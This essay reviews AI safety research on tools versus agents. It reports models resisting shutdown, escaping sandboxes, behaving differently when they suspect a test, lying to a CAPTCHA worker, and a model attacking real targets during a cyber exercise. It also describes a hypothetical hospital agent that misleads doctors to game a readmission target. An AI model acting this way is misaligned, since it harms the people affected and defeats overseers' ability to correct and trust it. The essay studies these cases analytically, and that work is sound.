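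Some reasoning no longer appears in text. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured the difficulty of the mathematics problems that models could solve without writing out their steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for the best earlier model, according to the Chinese news report *AI Has Learned “Mental Arithmetic”* (Ifeng, 2026). In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

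Even when a model's reasoning is written down, it can mislead. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a security exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's safeguards against cyberattacks were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

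*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, though Mythos 5 was the most striking case.

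Reading these sentences helped the investigators see which false belief accompanied the attack. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are right that no one can learn this much from the weights alone. But correcting the belief wouldn't necessarily have changed the behaviour, since the model sometimes attacked even when it could state the truth. A language agent's file of goals is therefore useful evidence about what it will do, but doesn't guarantee it.

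### Experiments on shutdown

Researchers have tested whether current models accept being turned off. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research describe the largest set of experiments in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). A model works through a few simple mathematics problems on a computer that it controls by typing commands. Partway through, it learns that the computer will shut down if it asks for the next problem. The researchers record whether it allows the shutdown or interferes with the mechanism.

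In early runs with no instruction about shutdown, OpenAI's o3 interfered with its shutdown 79 times out of 100. When the prompt told it to allow shutdown, it still interfered 7 times out of 100. The full study covered 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. Some models never or hardly ever interfered, while the most resistant did so up to 97 per cent of the time in some conditions, despite an explicit instruction not to.

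The wording of the prompt greatly affected how often models interfered with shutdown. They interfered more when told they would never run again. Oddly, they were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, the part of the input where developers normally put their most authoritative instructions.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind dispute what this means. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they point out that the models were told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which instruction took priority. When they told Gemini 2.5 Pro that allowing the shutdown mattered more, it stopped interfering altogether. They think the model had been trying to follow its instructions but had misjudged which came first.

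Schlatter and colleagues also tried clearer and more emphatic instructions. Most models then resisted less, but several still interfered in some runs, so ambiguity explains much but not all of the behaviour. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* cites the experiments as evidence that models resist shutdown "when faced with incomplete objectives". That description is fair even if the models have no wish to survive.

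Instrumental convergence can lead a system to resist shutdown just because staying on helps it reach its goal. Omohundro's chess robot stays on in order to win. A model that stays on to finish some arithmetic fits the same pattern, though the stakes are trivial and it may only have learned in training that finished tasks earn reward. For someone who needs to shut a system down, its motive matters less than whether it follows clear instructions every time. The experiments are good evidence that developers should state the priority of shutdown explicitly, but weak evidence about how an agent would behave if shutdown would ruin its long-term plan.

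### Agents in a leaky sandbox

Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, suggest that developers can reduce some of this behaviour. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the model was less likely to escape sandboxes in the company's controlled tests, even though it was better at finding security weaknesses.

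How often models escape depends heavily on what counts as an escape. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test in which a model is given a routine task in a weakened sandbox, and something outside the sandbox would help it finish. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that there are 26 such environments. The newer Claude models reached outside in 21 to 32 per cent of scenarios, but misused what they found in only 0.6 to 1.6 per cent. O'Rahilly and Kaviani report that earlier models misbehaved far more often once they had reached outside.

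When a model reaches outside its sandbox, whether that is alarming depends on what the model understood. An agent that follows a broken link to a shared folder may not realise that anyone wanted to keep it out. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced how often models reached outside by up to 96 per cent. This fits Rajamanoharan and Nanda's explanation of the shutdown experiments, in which models also behaved much better once people stated the limits clearly.

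Clear rules are a weak defence against an agent that has a reason to break them. Anthropic also uses a system called auto mode, which checks an agent's actions before they run and doesn't rely on the agent's cooperation. But such a monitor has to recognise a harmful action, and even rare failures can matter at scale. If an agent encountered 10,000 situations and misused what it found in 1 per cent of them, there would be about 100 cases of misuse.

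Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees, though he considers decisions about whether a new model crosses a risk threshold "a function of vibes". The rating matters beyond Mythos users because the same underlying model is available to all users as Fable 5.2, with stronger safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Those safeguards restrict what users can get from the model but do not change its goals.

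### When a model suspects a test

All these results come from tests, and models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarises work that includes its finding that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. Ifeng reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon went further and wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

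Anthropic has measured how often models appear to act on their awareness of being tested. An investigator with tools for examining a model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of its behaviour, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test was linked to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

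Cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, in which direction or by how much. The omission could matter a great deal. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of cases when it suspects a test and 20 per cent when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of evaluation runs, evaluators will measure a rate of about 1.8 per cent. If it suspects one in only 10 per cent of ordinary use, the real rate will be about 18 per cent. If the model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, its suspicion won't distort the measurement. In its written principles for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to behave consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing it.

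Evaluators can compare runs in which a model suspects a test with runs in which it doesn't, but this is difficult if the model nearly always suspects one. If only 40 of 1,000 runs showed no suspicion and the misbehaviour rate was 3 per cent, evaluators would expect to see misbehaviour about once among those 40. Those runs would also probably have the most ordinary tasks, so a difference in behaviour might come from the task. Researchers can instead suppress the internal signals that go with test awareness and see whether behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and misbehaviour became more common in some tests.

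A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. Mythos 5 attacked real people while reasoning that they were part of a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful actions in simulated environments as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model seemed to know that nobody would get hurt, since a model that excuses an attack by calling its victims simulated may do the same when they are real.

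## Which safety assumptions fit which architecture

People who disagree about AI safety are often picturing different systems. Someone picturing a protein predictor will find it obvious that people can switch it off, while someone picturing an agent that runs a company for years may not. Seven assumptions recur in these arguments. Five are reassuring and fit tools better than agents. The other two, that capable systems seek power and that their goals must be right the first time, are alarming and fit agents better.

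| Assumption | The system it fits | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| It has no motive to deceive | A tool or predictor trained on fixed data | Training that rewards users' reactions, or a task that is easier to finish by lying |
| It can be switched off | A tool, or an agent that puts shutdown ahead of its task | A goal that needs the system running, copies elsewhere, or users who can't manage without it |
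| Isolation is enough | An oracle whose answers are simple and easy to check | A gap in the barrier, or a person who carries out a dangerous answer |
| A person checks every action | A tool that gives few answers, which people can judge | Too many actions, actions nobody can judge, or reviewers who have got used to agreeing |
| Capable systems seek power | An agent with broad, long-term goals | Goals that end with the task, or no goals |
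| Its goals must be right first time | A single powerful agent that would resist correction | Developers who can still correct it, or errors too small to do much harm |
| Testing one model shows how the deployed system behaves | A fixed model working alone in conditions like the test | A new scaffold, contact with other agents, further training, or a model that recognises tests |

The assumption that a system has no motive to deceive can easily fail, because a task can give it one. The online companion to *If Anyone Builds It* quotes OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which describes the model trying to get a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps programs out of websites. The model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was a robot, and told the worker that it had a vision impairment. Lying was useful for the task, even though GPT-4 may have had no lasting goal that the lie served.

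Testing a single model can miss goals it adopts later. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They got that goal from another AI agent, not from a human. Testing one agent beforehand could have measured how readily it took on goals from strangers, but only if the testers had thought to check. A patchwork AGI would have no single model to test.

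### What an off switch requires

Shutting down a tool requires only a working off switch and someone willing to use it. A translation program has no reason to resist, since staying on after it translates a sentence doesn't improve the translation. An agent might resist if staying on would help it achieve its goals, so shutting it down also depends on what those goals are. However, Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the usual argument for expecting such resistance is incomplete.

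The case for expecting a catastrophe from goal-directed agents starts from instrumental convergence, since staying on helps with many goals. But it must also show that an agent would keep going when its actions were about to cause a catastrophe and people had asked it to stop. A catastrophe would set back most goals, and an agent may have several, including respecting what people want. Thorstad compares this to walking a dog that picks up something disgusting. The dog wants to eat it, but prefers to drop it once its owner says so.

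Thorstad finds the experiments by Schlatter and colleagues similarly limited. Nothing harmful would have happened in any run. Once the thirteen models were instructed to allow shutdown, most of the remaining resistance came from one of them, xAI's Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 72 per cent of runs, but in only 2 per cent when it was told that this instruction took priority over "literally any other".

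A theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar gives more support to the pessimists. They show that in some situations an agent's training never covered, most of the reward functions consistent with that training would favour avoiding shutdown. The agent is therefore likely to resist shutdown if it could equally well have learned any of those functions. Thorstad replies that learning doesn't work like that, since a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake won't steal an albino snake either, though it has never come across one. This is a good objection to treating all the functions as equally likely, but the simulated mouse that learned to run to a corner instead of to the cheese shows that training can still carry over in the wrong way.

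Thorstad's argument also assumes that the agent cares what people want, so an agent's off switch is only as reliable as the training that gave the agent its goals. This is a much stricter requirement than a tool has to meet.

Making an agent indifferent to shutdown also reduces its performance. Thornley's agents learn to have no preference between short and long runs. If a short run earns 1 coin and a long run earns 100, such an agent chooses each half the time and averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent would take the long run and earn 100. Thorstad calls this kind of loss a safety tax. The loss may be justified for an agent, but it would bring no benefit in a translation program.

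### Limited goals and slightly wrong ones

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal. People usually cite it as a warning that a superintelligent system could have a terrible goal. Drexler points out that it also allows a superintelligent system to have a very limited one. He argues that instrumental convergence applies only to goals of indefinite scope and duration. A system whose whole task is to translate one sentence gains nothing from having more computers next year. *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* gives the example of a player who cares most about winning their current timed chess game, and so shouldn't spend the time accumulating resources.

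Drexler also claims that essentially all practical tasks are, or could be, limited in this way, which seems too strong. A company can break "keep us profitable" into thousands of small tasks, but may find it easier to give the whole instruction to one agent. Long-term goals could also arise in training without anyone asking for them, as Grace acknowledges.

Whether a system's goals must be right the first time depends on whether people can correct them later and how much harm a small error does. Yudkowsky has argued that leaving out a single value could ruin the future. For instance, a system whose goals took no account of boredom might repeat one perfect moment forever. Grace answers that machine learning seldom makes this kind of mistake. Image generators trained on photographs, for example, almost never leave the nose off a face. People's values also differ, so there must be a range of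 values that most of us could live with, and a well-trained system's values might fall within it.

The comparison with faces applies to errors that people can see. Grace grants that a system might understand its situation and pretend to share its developers' goals until they released it. Its real goals could then be almost anything. Developers might well get only one chance to get a single powerful agent of that kind right, but they get many more with a service they inspect and replace every few months.

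### A diagnostic system in four stages

The safety assumptions that fit a product can change without anyone deciding that they should. Suppose a hospital buys a system that reads patients' records and lists likely diagnoses, with a probability for each. Its developers trained it on a fixed set of past cases, and a doctor decides what to do.

At this stage the reassuring assumptions mostly hold. Training didn't reward the system for how doctors react, so it has no motive to deceive them. The hospital can run it without an internet connection, or switch it off and go back to its old methods. A test on a thousand past cases is a good guide to its performance on similar patients. Human checking is the weakest safeguard, because doctors who see mostly correct answers stop looking for errors. The alarming assumptions don't apply because the system has no goals, so it can't have the wrong ones or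 seek power to achieve them.

The hospital now lets the system order scans and blood tests whenever the probability of a serious illness passes 5 per cent. The system sees 400 patients a day and orders three tests for each. A doctor who spent one minute on each of those 1,200 orders would need 20 hours, so a person no longer checks every action. The system is also no longer isolated, because it can send instructions to laboratories and scanning rooms. Testing the system on old cases is less informative than before, because its own orders now determine which results appear in the records it reads.

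The system still has no motive to deceive, because it applies a fixed rule and gains nothing from ordering more tests. The hospital can also still switch it off, but will be slower to do so once the staff have stopped ordering these tests themselves.

Suppose a hospital's managers put the system in a scaffold that lets it plan, and tell it to reduce the number of patients who return within 30 days of discharge. The system is now an agent, because it selects actions for their expected outcomes. Each month the hospital discharges 1,000 patients and 150 come back, 50 of them from a group of 100 frail patients. If the system arranges for the frail patients to go to a different hospital when they relapse, the readmission rate falls from 15 to 10 per cent without making anyone healthier. Doctors who understood this plan would object, so giving them a different reason for it would help the system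 meet its target.

The off switch becomes less certain to work, because the system can't reduce readmissions while it is off. Whether it would resist being switched off depends on its training. Power, such as more control over beds, staff and budgets, also becomes useful to it, since the instruction has no end date. If the managers had asked for one patient's discharge plan by this evening, the system would have had little use for any of these. The managers still don't have to get the goal right the first time, because it is a sentence they can rewrite if they notice what is wrong with it.

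**It learns from its own results.** Finally, the developers retrain the system every month on the outcomes of its own decisions, reinforcing whatever behaviour preceded fewer readmissions, which consequence-invariant training forbids. Suppose the system writes two kinds of discharge letter. One tells patients to come back if they are worried, and 12 per cent do. The other says that some pain is normal, and 8 per cent come back. Retraining favours the second letter even if some of the patients who stay at home are getting worse. This can happen without anyone intending it or the system reasoning about it.

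The habit is now in the weights, so deleting the instruction about readmissions may not remove it. Getting the goal right at the start matters much more than it did, though the hospital can still revert to an earlier version if it kept one. Each test also covers a model that the developers will replace within a month. Drexler, who is optimistic about AI services, gives a harsher example of the same kind of training. A learner with internet access and the objective of moving money into certain accounts could bet on a fall in share prices and then crash a power grid.

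A hospital that reviewed the system's safety only when the model changed would have missed two of these three steps, because neither the permission to order tests nor the instruction about readmissions changed the model's weights.

### Does the argument for catastrophe use two kinds of intelligence?

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard case for an AI catastrophe is invalid. They reconstruct it like this:

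1. People could realistically build superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. The first premise is about general intelligence, the kind humans have, but at a higher level. The second is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching any given goal. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them for ethical reasons, so a system with far more general intelligence should be able to do the same. A purely instrumental system can't, but it might also be harmless, like today's chess programs, which far outplay everyone but have no information about anything beyond the board.

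Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. Those who warn of catastrophe expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off and that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, but not that "some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon ask what would stop a program that can consider such tactics from also asking whether winning matters. They do accept that a highly capable instrumental system could cause very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

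The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent system could think about its final goal, but it would judge any alternative by the goal it already has. A system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible will judge any other goal by how many paperclips it would lead to, so it will nearly always keep its present goal.

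Häggström describes an exception to the assumption that a goal-directed agent will protect its current goal. A more powerful AI demands that a paperclip maximizer adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. It offers 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximizer agrees and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds if the maximizer refuses. The maximizer changes its goal because doing so will result in more paperclips.

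Häggström concedes that his reply would fail if three disputed claims in moral philosophy were all true: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and that discovering them would make it act on them. He doubts this but doesn't rule it out. Even if all three were true, people might not be safe, because the true morality might not favour keeping us around.

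Häggström is right that looking for more ways to reach a goal is different from questioning the goal, so Müller and Cannon have not shown that the argument is invalid. But his reply describes a system with one fixed final goal. A trained model may instead have many loosely ranked tendencies, and reflection could change how it ranks them. Their objection therefore has some force for real systems, but it offers little reassurance, because nothing guarantees that these changes would bring a model closer to human ethics.

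*Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* makes a similar charge about the word "goal-directed", and this one is harder to answer. Businesses want systems that reliably get a job done, whereas the argument for catastrophe depends on systems that would seize any opportunity to advance a goal. Commercial demand for reliable systems does not prove that anyone will build the other kind. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that defenders of the orthogonality thesis show that a superintelligence could have hostile goals, but the thesis is then used to suggest that it probably would. How likely that is depends on how developers train the system. The argument does not apply to a predictor without final goals, however intelligent it is.

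### What AI experts expect

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Most were academics who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. These four statements bear most directly on tools and agents:

| Statement | Share who agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
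|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

Field found that the answers formed two clusters. In the one Field calls "AI as a controllable tool", people who expected AIs to be tools also tended to think that we can turn them off and that the risks are overstated. In the other, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", people who expected self-preservation drives also tended to think researchers should worry about catastrophe. But Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the other, so many experts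 must hold some beliefs from each cluster.

The groups disagreed much more about the off switch than about self-preservation. If that pattern is real, they disagree mainly about whether people could cope with such drives, and less about whether the drives will appear. The sample is too weak to settle this. Only about 10 per cent of the people Field emailed responded, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond. Every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one seventh, so there were probably only seven of them. Most came from the same fellowship programme that ran the survey.

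Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than people), 15 per cent thought we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. Field also had participants read a short article, usually one warning about AI or other new technology, and their views hardly changed. That counts against the idea that more reading would reduce scepticism.

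The statements also didn't specify the kind of AI. "We can always turn it off" could be true of the hospital's system when it only gave advice but false after a year of retraining, so two people picturing the system at different stages could disagree and both be right.

Newer surveys are larger but measure how worried people are more than which kind of system they expect. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, letting them see one another's reasons and revise their answers. On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from AI misalignment by 2030 at about 17 per cent, or 9 per cent if companies and governments took practical precautions. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, a much lower bar than human extinction.

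*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 4,260 researchers, gives a very different impression. Asked for their biggest worry, only 3 per cent named existential risk and 4 per cent named alignment and control. Far more named misuse by people. The question allowed only one worry, so researchers who gave other answers may still take these risks seriously. The answers date from the summer of 2024, before agents were in wide use, and the response rate was under 8 per cent.

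Officials may be more alarmed than researchers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that respondents were very confident that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. An AI outside human control could be an agent that resists shutdown, but it could equally be a trading program that nobody has time to supervise.
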